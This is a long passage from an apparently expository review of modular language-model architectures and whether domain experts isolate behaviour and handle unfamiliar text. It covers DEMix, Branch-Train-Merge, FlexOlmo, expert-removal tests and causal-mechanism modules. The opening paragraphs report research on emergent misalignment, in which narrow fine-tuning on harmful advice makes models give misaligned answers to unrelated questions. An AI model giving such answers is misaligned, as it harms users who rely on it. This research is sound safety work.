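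Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Their modules produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, while about 99% of answers remained coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and a single rank-one LoRA module was enough to produce it.

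A rank-one module is the smallest that LoRA allows. Its two matrices are just a column b and a row a, so the layer computes

h = Wx + b(a · x)

Training only a tiny module doesn't restrict its effect to a narrow set of inputs. On a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the module has 8,192 parameters. For every input x, it adds the same vector b, multiplied by the number a · x. Training on medical questions pushes a · x to be large on those questions, but doesn't push it to zero on questions about politics or history. If adding b makes harmful medical advice more likely by making harmful answers more likely in general, the module will have that effect wherever a · x is large enough.

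These experiments show that a module can change a model's behaviour on inputs far from the module's training data, even though every weight of the base model stays the same. The training data contained harmful answers, so the results don't suggest that a module for hotel reviews would make a model hostile. Turner and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning, so the choice of LoRA isn't the cause. Freezing the base model still has one clear advantage, since removing the module restores the original behaviour exactly.

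## Experts trained separately on different domains

The modules discussed so far were small additions to a finished model. Developers can take modularity further by training a separate expert, with millions or billions of parameters, only on text from each domain. The system then weights each expert's contribution according to the input. Given the five premises, the practical questions are whether such a system handles unfamiliar text better than a monolithic model, and whether changing one expert affects the system's behaviour in other domains.

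### How developers build and join experts

Developers usually start from a base model and make one expert per domain by copying either the whole model or part of each layer. When they copy only part, they usually copy the *feed-forward network*, which processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. The experts then share the *attention* part, which moves information between tokens. Each expert trains on one domain, such as court opinions or program code. The developers then join the experts in one of three ways.

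The simplest way to combine the experts is to mix their predictions. Suppose that after the words "the patient received the", a medical expert gives "vaccine" a probability of 0.30 and a news expert gives it 0.10. If the medical expert has a weight of 0.8 and the news expert 0.2, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. This takes more compute than running one expert, because both have to run. Averaging the experts' parameters instead produces a single model of the original size, but works only if the experts are still fairly similar. The third way is to put the experts side by side inside one network and add a router, which picks a few of them for each token in each layer.

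Many of these studies measure *perplexity*, which is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to the N tokens of a test text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 14 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

### One feed-forward expert per domain

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2022) replaced every feed-forward network in a language model with eight expert networks, one for each domain in the training data: newswire, computer science papers, court opinions, medical papers, web pages, news articles, Reddit comments and Amazon reviews. During training, every token of a court opinion went through the legal expert in every layer. The experts were separate, but they trained together with shared attention layers, which learned from all eight domains.

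New text may come without a domain label or belong to none of the eight domains. DEMix therefore treats the domain D as unknown and uses Bayes' rule to estimate it from the text so far, written x:

P(D = j | x) = P(x | D = j) · P(D = j) / Σᵢ P(x | D = i) · P(D = i)

Here P(x | D = j) is the probability that the model gives the text when it uses expert j. Suppose the prior probabilities are equal, the medical expert gives the text four times the probability that the news expert does, and the other experts give it almost none. The medical expert then gets a weight of 0.8 and the news expert 0.2, and the system mixes the experts' predictions with these weights. No router needs training, because the weights are computed from the experts' probabilities.

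The prior P(D = j) can be equal for all domains or a running average of the weights on earlier text. Gururangan and colleagues got the best results by estimating it in advance from 100 sequences (about 100,000 tokens) from the test domain. These sequences need no labels, but the best version of the system therefore uses a sample from the new domain.

They compared DEMix with monolithic models that had the same training compute and an equal amount of data from each domain. The novel domains were research papers on language processing, breaking news, contracts, COVID-19 papers, GitHub code, old books, tweets and Yelp reviews. These are average perplexities for the smallest and largest models:

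| | Training domains, 125M | Training domains, 1.3B | Novel domains, 125M | Novel domains, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 19.9 | 13.6 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| DEMix, one expert | 18.4 | 13.8 | 28.8 | 21.1 |
| DEMix, mixture with estimated prior | 17.8 | 13.4 | 21.4 | 17.0 |

On the novel domains, the mixture's advantage was 3.9 points for the smallest model and 0.1 for the largest, so this experiment gives little reason to expect a benefit at larger sizes. The largest DEMix model also had 7 billion parameters in total, compared with 1.3 billion for the monolithic one.

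The results in the middle row are worse for modularity. They use the single expert with the lowest perplexity on each novel domain, which nobody could identify in advance. Perplexity was still 4 points worse than the monolithic model's at the larger size. COVID-19 papers, for example, resemble both medical papers and news, so a system limited to one expert loses what the others could contribute.

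To adapt DEMix to a new domain, the researchers added an expert by copying the one with the highest posterior probability on that domain and training only the copy, for an hour on eight GPUs. Continued training of the monolithic model on COVID-19 papers steadily raised its perplexity on the original domains, but adding an expert to DEMix did not. With eight more experts, the largest model's perplexity fell from 17.0 to 12.5 on the new domains and stayed at 13.4 on the old ones. By then the new domains were training domains, so this is evidence that DEMix can adapt with little compute once data arrive, and doesn't bear on its performance before that.

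### Copying the whole model

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, removed the shared layers too. They used half of the compute budget to train one "seed" model on all eight domains, then trained eight copies of it, each on one domain, without communication between them. "Merging" just means adding the finished expert to the collection. To predict text, the system mixes the experts' outputs with the same Bayesian weights as DEMix, again with a prior estimated from a sample of the test domain.

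The comparison used the domains of the DEMix study. These are perplexities for experts of 1.3 billion parameters, all with the same number of training updates:

| | Training domains | Novel domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| DEMix | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Eight domain experts | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Eight domain experts, no seed phase | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight experts on random parts of the data | 17.4 | 20.4 |

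The last row is good evidence that the eight domain experts' lead comes from dividing the data by domain rather than from their combined 10.4 billion parameters. Experts trained on random parts of the data are just as large but did worse than the monolithic model. The seed phase lowered perplexity by only 0.3 on the training domains but by 1.5 on the novel ones, so the general training the experts shared mattered most on unfamiliar text.

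The experts also did better on familiar domains, so the relevant measure is effective robustness, or how much better they do on novel domains than their in-domain score predicts. The study's smaller models allow a rough estimate. Experts of 350 million parameters and a monolithic model of 750 million both had a perplexity of 14.7 on the training domains. On the novel domains, the experts scored 18.6 and the monolithic model 19.3, so the experts did slightly better than predicted. Experts of 125 million parameters scored 17.2 on the training domains and 22.4 on the novel ones. Interpolating between the monolithic models gives about 21.9 on novel domains for the same in-domain score, so at that size the experts did slightly worse than predicted. Most of the gain on new domains therefore seems to come from a general improvement in modelling text.

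Averaging the experts' parameters equally gave a perplexity of 18.0 on the training domains and 19.5 on the novel ones, worse than the monolithic model on both. Averaging the parameters in proportion to the Bayesian weights lowered perplexity on the training domains to 13.4, which was still worse than mixing predictions. In experiments with smaller models, averaging experts that had no seed phase produced perplexities in the thousands, although the experts had started from the same random parameters.

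The method also scaled to more domains. A set of 64 experts with 22.4 billion parameters in total matched a monolithic 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with 2.5 times as much compute. Later work changed how developers divide the data and join the experts. *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) describes one version that finds the domains by automatic clustering, and presents another that trains experts for different languages. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) puts the feed-forward networks of the separate copies side by side, averages their attention layers, and then fine-tunes the entire model with a router. This produces one ordinary network, but the fine-tuning updates every expert on the combined data, so the experts' parameters are no longer isolated.

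### Experts around a frozen model

A developer who already has a good model can freeze it and train experts beside it. Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024) did this with a model of 1.58 billion parameters in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*, and called the method Modular Domain Experts (MoDE). They divided the model into three blocks. Each expert adds two transformer layers alongside each block, and a small gate (a soft router) weights the outputs of the experts and the frozen block. They trained one expert on program code and another on mathematics. Because the outputs of separately trained experts can interfere with each other, they then tuned the experts and the gate together on a mixture of both domains. They trained the monolithic alternatives, full fine-tuning and LoRA, on the same mixture. The figures show the percentage of next tokens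 predicted correctly. English literature was outside both experts' domains.

| | Mathematics | Code | English literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 77.18 | 67.89 | 47.95 |
| LoRA | 75.79 | 65.71 | 49.05 |
| Experts trained separately, then tuned together | 77.47 | 67.83 | 49.50 |
| Experts trained separately, then only the gate tuned | 76.99 | 66.94 | 49.07 |
| Experts trained together from the start | 76.87 | 67.39 | 49.47 |

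MoDE matched the fully fine-tuned model on its two domains, mathematics and code, and lost less performance on literature, but it had about 1.5 times as many parameters. Experts that had never trained separately did equally well on literature, so the better retention is more likely due to the frozen base. Separate training added 0.6 points in mathematics and 0.4 in code, and only when joint tuning followed it. The literature score measures forgetting, because the base model's pretraining covered a wide range of ordinary language, so it is little evidence of how well MoDE handles code or mathematics from unfamiliar sources.

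*FlexOlmo* applies the same idea to organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a public model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text, then simulated seven data owners with collections of news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each owner puts a copy of the public model's feed-forward networks next to the originals and trains only the copy, plus a vector for the router, on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The original networks and the attention layers stay frozen.

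The router's score for expert i on a token with vector x is rᵢ · x + bᵢ. The vector rᵢ starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents and is then trained together with the expert. Each expert is trained with only the public expert as an alternative, so bᵢ is a negative number that makes the expert less likely to be selected once there are several. Combining the experts only requires stacking their vectors into one matrix. The router can then be tuned on public documents that resemble the private ones, though this step is optional. The router selects four of the eight experts for each token, so 20 billion of the full system's 37 billion parameters are active at a time.

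The experts combined well only if each had trained next to the frozen public expert. A version with four experts trained this way averaged between 44.4 and 46.7 over 24 tasks, depending on how the researchers set up the router. When the experts had trained in complete isolation, the average was 38.8, hardly better than the public model's 36.9.

With all eight experts, the average score over 31 tasks rose from the public model's 42.4 to 52.4. Mixing the predictions of separately trained models, as in Branch-Train-Merge, produced an average of 47.6. (The paper's summary gives an average relative gain of 41%, but these averages imply 24%.) The gain was much larger in mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and code (1.1 to 17.2) than in a group of five question-answering tasks (58.8 to 59.8). The mathematics and code experts still scored higher than the combined model on their own subjects, at 53.1 and 21.0.

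Several of the benchmarks, such as common-sense questions, fall outside every expert's domain, so the evaluation goes beyond the training domains. But unlike the DEMix evaluation, it has no separate group of new domains, and one of its general tests, the widely used exam benchmark MMLU, is not fully independent of the Reddit data. Shi and colleagues selected Reddit communities using search queries adapted from MMLU's test questions, then had a language model rewrite the posts as questions in formats modelled on MMLU. The system's rise on MMLU from 55.9 to 60.4 is therefore weak evidence about how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

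### Extending the method to post-training

The systems above learn mainly by predicting text. A chat assistant also goes through *post-training*, which consists of supervised fine-tuning and often reinforcement learning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) built experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety around a finished 7-billion-parameter assistant. The mathematics and code experts also went through *mid-training*, which is further text prediction on material from their domains.

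Freezing all the shared layers, as in FlexOlmo, no longer worked. The tool-use expert had to learn new special tokens, and it scored 20.3 with the token embeddings and output layer frozen but 46.4 when they could change. Reinforcement learning in mathematics made no progress until the researchers unfroze the shared layers as well. Each expert therefore finishes training with its own version of some shared weights. To combine the experts, the method averages these versions and trains a new router on 5% of the fine-tuning data. Adding an expert can change weights that all the others use, so the experts' parameters are only partly isolated.

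| | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assistant | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Combined experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Monolithic, without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Monolithic, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |

The overall score also includes general knowledge and reasoning. Morrison and colleagues emphasise the modular model's lead over the monolithic model without mid-training, but two of the four experts had that stage, so the monolithic model with mid-training, in the last row, is the fairer comparison. It is 1.4 points ahead overall and almost ten ahead in code, although the experts are better on safety. The main practical argument for the modular version is that developers can replace one expert without retraining the others.

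Chat, knowledge and reasoning were outside the four experts' target domains. Knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed from those of the initial assistant, but chat scores fell by ten points. As with MoDE, these comparisons test whether the system kept its old abilities. No category compares familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task, so the results don't show whether the mathematics expert learned skills that carry over to new problems or only patterns specific to its training datasets.

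### Removing an expert

Deleting an expert is the most direct test of behavioural isolation, since performance should then fall only on that expert's domain.

If a system mixes predictions, simple algebra limits the damage elsewhere. Let w be the weight of expert j, Pⱼ its prediction, and P′ the system's prediction after removing it and rescaling the other weights. The original prediction was P = (1 − w)P′ + wPⱼ, so

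P − P′ = w(Pⱼ − P′)

When a model's prediction is a weighted average of its experts' predictions, deleting an expert with weight w changes each next-token probability by w times the difference between that expert's probability and the weighted average of the others. That difference is at most 1, so no probability changes by more than w. For example, if the reviews expert has a weight of 0.01 on a court opinion, deleting it changes no probability by more than one percentage point. DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge both mix predictions, and their weights were usually concentrated on a few experts. The limit doesn't apply to a router inside the network, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to all later layers.

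Gururangan and colleagues removed each DEMix expert in turn from their smallest model and measured perplexity on that expert's domain. Average perplexity rose from 18.2 to 28.5, close to the 30.6 of models that had never trained on the domain, so most of what the system had learned about a domain was in its expert. For court opinions, perplexity rose from 8.9 to 20.9, compared with 22.7 for a model without legal training. For web pages and news, perplexity after removal was higher than in a model that had never trained on the domain. The researchers caution that removing an expert can't guarantee forgetting, because the shared attention layers also learned from its domain.

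Li and colleagues found a similar rise, from 17.2 to 26.6, for fully separate experts of the same size. The seed model had trained on all eight domains, so the remaining experts still had some knowledge of the deleted domain. With a seed trained only on JavaScript code, the rise was larger, from 19.2 to 32.8. Removing an expert therefore doesn't guarantee forgetting if the seed data included its domain, and even if it didn't, another domain may contain similar text.

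Both experiments report perplexity only on the removed domain, so they show that the expert was needed there but not that removing it was harmless elsewhere. Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo and measured both effects. Scores for writing news fell, while scores on other tasks changed little. This result covers one of seven experts. The model's answers on other tasks may also have changed even where its scores were similar. Four of eight experts are active for each token, so the news expert probably helps process a good deal of text that isn't news, and another expert takes its place when it is removed.

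Removing an expert has a more definite effect for data owners, because no other expert was trained on their data and deleting the expert's weights therefore removes the data from the system. While the expert is in use, some of its training text may be recoverable. Shi and colleagues prompted their models with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and recovered 1.6% of the documents from the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% from the combined system and 0.1% from a model that was not trained on them.

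Post-training experiments by Morrison and colleagues offer indirect evidence. The researchers added experts one at a time, so comparing successive versions shows what each expert contributes, although the router and some shared weights also changed at each step. The model scored 74.9 on safety without the safety expert and 94.0 with it, and no other category score differed by more than 1.9 points. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed every other category score by less than two points.

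The first expert's effects spread much further beyond its own domain. Adding the mathematics expert to the initial assistant raised the mathematics score by 34.3 points, but it also raised safety by 18.2 and lowered chat by 5.5. This is probably because the researchers mixed general instruction data into each expert's training to preserve its broader abilities. A mathematics expert trained without this data scored 43.2 on safety instead of 72.7. The original mathematics expert had therefore learned a good deal besides mathematics, and later experts trained on the same general data had less left to change.

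The experts also depended on running together. The system scored 56.2 in mathematics with all five experts active, including the one that preserves the initial assistant. It scored 19.5 with only the router's top three active, below the initial assistant's 23.6. If one expert had contained the whole skill and the router had reliably selected it, switching off the two lowest-ranked experts should have made little difference.

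### Experts that form in joint training

The experts in a jointly trained mixture-of-experts model do not necessarily specialize in domains such as mathematics or Arabic, even though different tokens go to different experts. Gururangan and colleagues found that GShard, an earlier design of this kind, spread text from every domain over nearly all its experts. Their largest GShard model had lower perplexity than DEMix on the training domains (12.7 against 13.4) but slightly higher perplexity on the novel ones (17.2 against 17.0).

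*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) ran a much stricter test on Command A+, Cohere's open model with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has one expert that is always active and 128 others, from which the router selects eight for each token. The study recorded which experts the router favoured for six kinds of text, assigned a family of 16 experts to each kind, and registered these assignments as predictions before switching any experts off.

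They then blocked one family at a time and measured how much the model's average loss rose on each kind of text. A family counted as a module if blocking it raised the loss on its own kind of text clearly more than blocking 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it raised the loss on any other kind. The results below come from text they had not used to choose the families. The loss is in nats, so a rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

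| Family | Rise on its own text | Threshold from random experts | Largest rise elsewhere | Module by strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No |

Blocking the Arabic family raised perplexity on Arabic text from about 8 to 49 and did far less damage to other text. Spanish and mathematics passed on the raw figures, Spanish by only 0.002, but failed under the strict rule, which allows for sampling error. Every family except general reasoning mattered for its own kind of text, but most were not selective for it.

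The apparent effect of blocking a family also depended on how it was measured. Blocking the mathematics family looks fairly selective from the losses in the table, but it reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics problems and by 11 on a general reasoning test. Blocking the code family made code text much harder to predict but had no detectable effect on solving programming problems. The accuracy tests had only 25 to 80 questions each, so the programming test may have been too small to show an effect.

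Salomone and colleagues checked their procedure in two ways. It recovered the separation between language and task experts that earlier work had reported in a Qwen model, so it can detect such structure. When they repeated the test at higher numerical precision, Arabic was again the only module. They could not test for false positives because they had no model known to lack modules, and they draw no conclusion about how common modules are in other models.

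The study is good evidence against inferring modularity from architecture. Command A+ has physically separate experts and a router that sends different text to different experts, yet five of the six predicted families did not behave as modules. Ordinary joint training does not penalise an expert for being useful in several domains, and sharing a computation between mathematics and general reasoning may well lower the loss.

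This result doesn't refute the case for separate training, because the researchers identified those families from the router's behaviour after training and hadn't assigned them to domains during it. A DEMix expert for court opinions was trained only on that text, which gives a much stronger reason to expect specialisation, and Salomone and colleagues cite work in which clean modules appeared when training was designed to produce them. But separately trained systems should have to pass the same kind of test. The DEMix and Branch-Train-Merge experiments removed experts without comparing the effect with that of removing random experts or measuring the damage elsewhere.

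### Storage, repeated learning and lost transfer

Separate experts take up a lot of storage. At the largest size, Branch-Train-Merge stored eight times as many parameters as the monolithic model it beat. A FlexOlmo system with three active experts scored 52.8 on average, against 49.8 for a monolithic model with the same training compute, but needed about 2.5 times as much computation to run. Mixing the predictions of complete models takes even more computation unless the system can skip models with negligible weight.

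Training experts separately also repeats work. Morrison and colleagues trained each of their four post-training experts on general instructions as well as its own subject, because its other abilities dropped sharply without the general instructions. Their method saves work when only one domain changes, but they have to retrain every expert when they upgrade the initial assistant to a better base model.

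Separation can also prevent one domain from helping another. Compared with a monolithic model trained on the data in their natural proportions, using only the matching expert in the largest DEMix model lowered perplexity on Amazon reviews from 14.0 to 12.6, but raised it from 13.8 to 14.6 on web pages and from 12.5 to 13.3 on news. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that varied domains like web pages and news overlap with the others and so benefit from shared training. Mixing all the experts reduced perplexity to 14.3 on web pages and 13.1 on news, still higher than the monolithic model's.

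Separate training can also score lower than joint training when a single model is allowed to use all the data. Shi and colleagues compared the four-expert version of FlexOlmo, which averaged 47.8, with a mixture-of-experts model trained jointly on all the domains. The joint model scored 51.5 when it saw the same amount of data, which took twice the compute. With the same compute, it saw half the data and scored 46.3, so separate training did better at equal compute.

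## Separating what is shared from what is specific

When experts train on separate domains, each has to learn what the domains have in common, and nothing in its training separates this shared knowledge from the peculiarities of its own data. Another approach uses one module for what all the datasets share and others for what is specific to each. On new data, the system could keep the shared module and drop or replace the specific ones. If this worked, it would satisfy the third premise directly, because the shared module would hold knowledge of the task and the specific modules would hold knowledge of the individual datasets. The difficulty is getting each kind of knowledge into the intended module.

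### Independent causal mechanisms

The idea comes from research on causality. According to the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*, the process that generates a set of variables consists of separate parts, none of which informs or influences the others. Gendron, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Independent Causal Mechanisms?*, tried to build such parts into a language model. They take the principle from the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) and later work by Schölkopf. In symbols, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

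P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) · … · P(vₙ | causes of vₙ)

Each factor is a mechanism, and a change in the world can alter one factor while the others stay the same.

The earlier example of tweets about a politician shows why this could help. The author's opinion y causes the words x, so the mechanisms are P(y) and P(x | y), and the scandal changes only P(y). A system that stores the two factors separately has to update only one number, whereas a classifier that stores only P(y | x) has to revise its answer for every phrase.

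However, the principle describes the process that generates the data, and a network's modules match that process only if something in training makes them match. The principle also doesn't imply that the variables are statistically independent. In the example, opinion and wording are closely related, even though P(y) and P(x | y) can change separately. Testing whether two modules' outputs are independent therefore doesn't show whether the modules correspond to separate mechanisms.

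### One invariant module and two specific ones

Gendron and colleagues built a system from four copies of LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. One copy is the router, one is meant to be *domain-invariant*, and two are *domain-specific*. Training updates only small LoRA modules, so the system has only slightly more parameters than a single base model.

The router learns without domain labels. It turns the tokens of an input into vectors, adds up their distances to a central point (a *centroid*) for each specific module, and switches on the module with the nearest centroid. With r for a token's vector and c for the chosen centroid, the routing loss is

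L_R = MSE(sg(c), r) + ν · MSE(c, sg(r))

where MSE is the mean squared difference and sg, or *stop-gradient*, treats a quantity as a constant during training. The first term therefore pulls the vectors towards the centroid, and the second pulls the centroid towards the vectors.

The invariant module processes every input. A shared output layer takes its last hidden state together with that of the active specific module, and predicts the next token from both. To keep the two modules from learning the same things, the training loss includes their *mutual information*, which measures how much one hidden state reveals about the other:

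I(H_inv, H_dom) = KL( P(H_inv, H_dom) ‖ P(H_inv) · P(H_dom) )

This is zero exactly when the two states are independent. The full loss is

L = L_out + 0.1 · L_inv + 0.1 · L_dom + 0.1 · L_R + 0.01 · L_I

L_out is the prediction loss of the whole system, L_inv and L_dom are the prediction losses of the two modules on their own, and L_I is the sum of the mutual information terms.

Gendron and colleagues tested the system on text versions of two visual puzzle datasets, ACRE and RAVEN. ACRE requires working out causal relations from a few examples, and RAVEN requires completing a pattern of figures. Each dataset comes in two formats, ordinary English and symbols, and has two out-of-distribution sets. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is for two models, each trained on one format, with the correct model always chosen.

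| Test set | One model, both formats | Whole modular system | Invariant module alone | Two models, one per format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE, text | 83.2 | 65.3 | 89.1 | 99.7 |
| ACRE, symbols | 89.1 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| ACRE, new shapes and colours, text | 83.2 | 66.3 | 85.1 | 100.0 |
| ACRE, new shapes and colours, symbols | 88.1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| ACRE, more positive examples, text | 91.1 | 63.4 | 92.1 | 99.4 |
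| ACRE, more positive examples, symbols | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 99.9 |
| RAVEN, text | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |
| RAVEN, symbols | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| RAVEN, four figures, text | 67.3 | 70.3 | 63.4 | 55.7 |
| RAVEN, four figures, symbols | 74.3 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 44.2 |
| RAVEN, one figure inside another, text | 67.3 | 51.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| RAVEN, one figure inside another, symbols | 19.8 | 22.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |

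Gendron and colleagues conclude that the system can outperform the single model, particularly on the hardest shifted sets, and that the invariant module learned more general knowledge than ordinary training provides. On ACRE, the invariant module equals or beats the single model in all six rows. But the single model was about as accurate on ACRE's shifted sets as on its familiar one, so these results provide little evidence about robustness. On RAVEN, where accuracy does fall under shift, the invariant module trails the single model on three of the four shifted sets and beats it by four points on the other. Average accuracy over these four sets is 57.2% for the single model, 53.7% for the whole system and 53.0% for the invariant module.

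Even these differences are uncertain, because each task had only one training run. Nearly all the newly trained models' accuracies are multiples of 1/101, which suggests that each test set has about a hundred questions, so a four-point lead may amount to four questions.

The result on ACRE text is particularly hard to interpret. The invariant module scored 89.1% alone and the matching specific module 87.1%, yet the system that combined them scored 65.3%. Giving each module its own output layer and adding the outputs raised the score to between 84% and 92%, which suggests that the shared layer caused the drop. But a system that kept the shared layer and used a different clustering method also reached 90.1%, even though the two methods sorted the inputs in much the same way. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of the difference between these scores is due to chance.

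The last column of the table shows that a plain division by format gives almost perfect accuracy on ACRE but the lowest average on RAVEN's shifted sets, 40.0%. Learning both formats together therefore seems to have helped on RAVEN under shift, although the figures in that column come from an earlier study, so the training may have differed. The modular system without its invariant module also did badly on the shifted sets, averaging 41.6%. That supports having a module that learns from all the data, but the single model learns from all the data too. This comparison also doesn't show that the mutual information loss contributed anything, because it removes the whole invariant module and not just the loss.

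### Why low mutual information is weak evidence

The measured mutual information fell below 0.0001 during training, but Gendron and colleagues had to estimate it from batches of 16 inputs, so the estimate probably misses some dependence. The modules' hidden states remained correlated, which they would not be if they were independent, and the correlation was stronger at test time than in training. The researchers attribute this correlation to a general mechanism from pretraining that all the modules share and mainly rely on.

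An exact measurement of zero would not settle the matter either. Take the earlier classifier with two cues, where the task cue is right 80% of the time in every setting and the data cue is right 95% of the time in training only. Suppose the separation works perfectly, so that the invariant module gives the task cue's answer and a specific module gives the data cue's. In the training data the two answers agree in 77 of 100 cases, because both cues tend to match the label. The mutual information between them is

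I = 1 + 0.77 · log₂ 0.77 + 0.23 · log₂ 0.23 ≈ 0.22 bits

If the modules swap cues, so that the invariant module follows the data cue, the mutual information is again 0.22, because it is symmetric. If one module always gives the same answer, the mutual information is zero. Minimising mutual information alone therefore does not distinguish the right assignment from the reversed one, and favours a useless module over both. In an earlier version of the paper, Gendron and colleagues explain that they added L_inv and L_dom to prevent such a collapse. These terms push each module towards the right answer, so the modules agree more often, which works against minimising mutual information.

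The data could break the symmetry, because the invariant module learns from every domain and each specific module learns from only one. What counts as "invariant" then depends on which domains the router finds. In this experiment, it separated text from symbols perfectly. A feature common to both formats therefore counts as invariant, even if it is a shortcut that works only for the arrangement of figures in the training puzzles. The RAVEN tests used new arrangements that appeared in neither format's training data. The overlap rule raised the same difficulty in MNLI's ten genres.

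Gendron and colleagues say they do not try to represent the puzzles' true mechanisms, which are unknown. Even a model that had learned the right mechanisms might not be able to combine them. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) reports that language models learned individual causal mechanisms from artificial data but struggled to combine them into new causal chains. The models could handle a shifted distribution when training included some examples from it.

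### Unchanged modules and changed behaviour

Gendron and colleagues also trained the system on ACRE first and RAVEN afterwards, with two new specific modules for RAVEN. The router didn't activate the ACRE modules on RAVEN inputs, so their weights stayed the same. On ACRE puzzles written as symbols, accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 90.1%, while a single model trained on the same sequence ended at 37.6%. On ACRE puzzles written as text, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 8.9%, about the same as the single model's 7.9%, even though the ACRE modules hadn't changed.

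The paper's main text attributes the problem to the way the system combines its modules, since the shared output layer kept learning on RAVEN. An appendix instead attributes it to a collapsed module, and reports that the two ACRE modules no longer fully corresponded to the two formats. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because later training cannot damage a module that it doesn't change. Other parts of the system did change. The invariant module's own accuracy on ACRE text dropped from 89.1% to 28.7%, and the researchers had to retrain the router to include the new modules.

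Their theoretical analysis describes one way for such effects to spread. They ask whether setting one module's hidden state by intervention, written do(H₁), would leave another's distribution unchanged:

P(H₂ | do(H₁)) = P(H₂)

This equality fails when the system has an invariant module. The first specific module affects the loss, which changes the invariant module, which then affects how the second specific module trains. Gendron and colleagues argue that zero mutual information would restore the equality. That seems doubtful, because the invariant and specific modules still feed one output layer, and the gradient for each depends on what the other contributes to the prediction.

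The same experiment produced the best result for the modular design. After training on ACRE and then RAVEN, the modular system averaged 65.6% on RAVEN's four shifted sets, compared with 53.7% after training on RAVEN alone. The single model averaged 57.2% after RAVEN alone and 46.0% after both. Most of the modular system's gain came from one set, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 83.3%, so this result also needs repeated runs.

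### Language and task adapters

An older design avoids having to discover the domains. In *MAD-X* (2020), Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues divided a multilingual system into *language adapters* and *task adapters*. They trained each language adapter to predict hidden words in plain text of one language. They then froze the English adapter, placed a task adapter on top of it and trained only the task adapter, on labelled English examples. To do the task in another language, the system keeps the task adapter and replaces the language adapter:

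training: base + English adapter + task adapter
use: base + Guaraní adapter + task adapter

This worked well for recognising names, especially in languages with little or no text in the base model's pretraining data.

The developer has to know which language each text is in and needs unlabelled text in the new language, but no labelled examples. A language can be learned without the task, and the method relies on this. The English adapter therefore already supplies much of what is specific to English before the task adapter starts training. But the task adapter trains only together with the English adapter, so nothing forces it to be independent of English.

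Separating language from task also does not remove dataset shortcuts. The overlap rule in MNLI links sentence pairs to labels, so a language adapter trained on plain text would not be expected to learn it. The task adapter can learn the rule and would then apply it in every language. To separate the shortcut in the same way, a developer would need data from which a model could learn the shortcut without the task.

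### Models that absorb a known bias

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), created such a part on purpose. They first trained a *bias-only model* that could see only the features they suspected of being misleading. For MNLI, these included whether all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. They then froze it and trained the main model jointly with it, multiplying the two sets of predictions in what is called a *product of experts*:

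p̂(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · b(y | x)

Here b is the bias-only model's probability for label y, p is the main model's, and the training loss applies to the product p̂. After training, the developer discards b and uses p alone.

The two-cue example shows why this can work. A bias-only model given the data cue supplies that cue's log-odds of 2.94, so the joint loss is lowest when the main model supplies 1.39 for the task cue and nothing for the data cue. The main model alone is then right 80% of the time in both settings.

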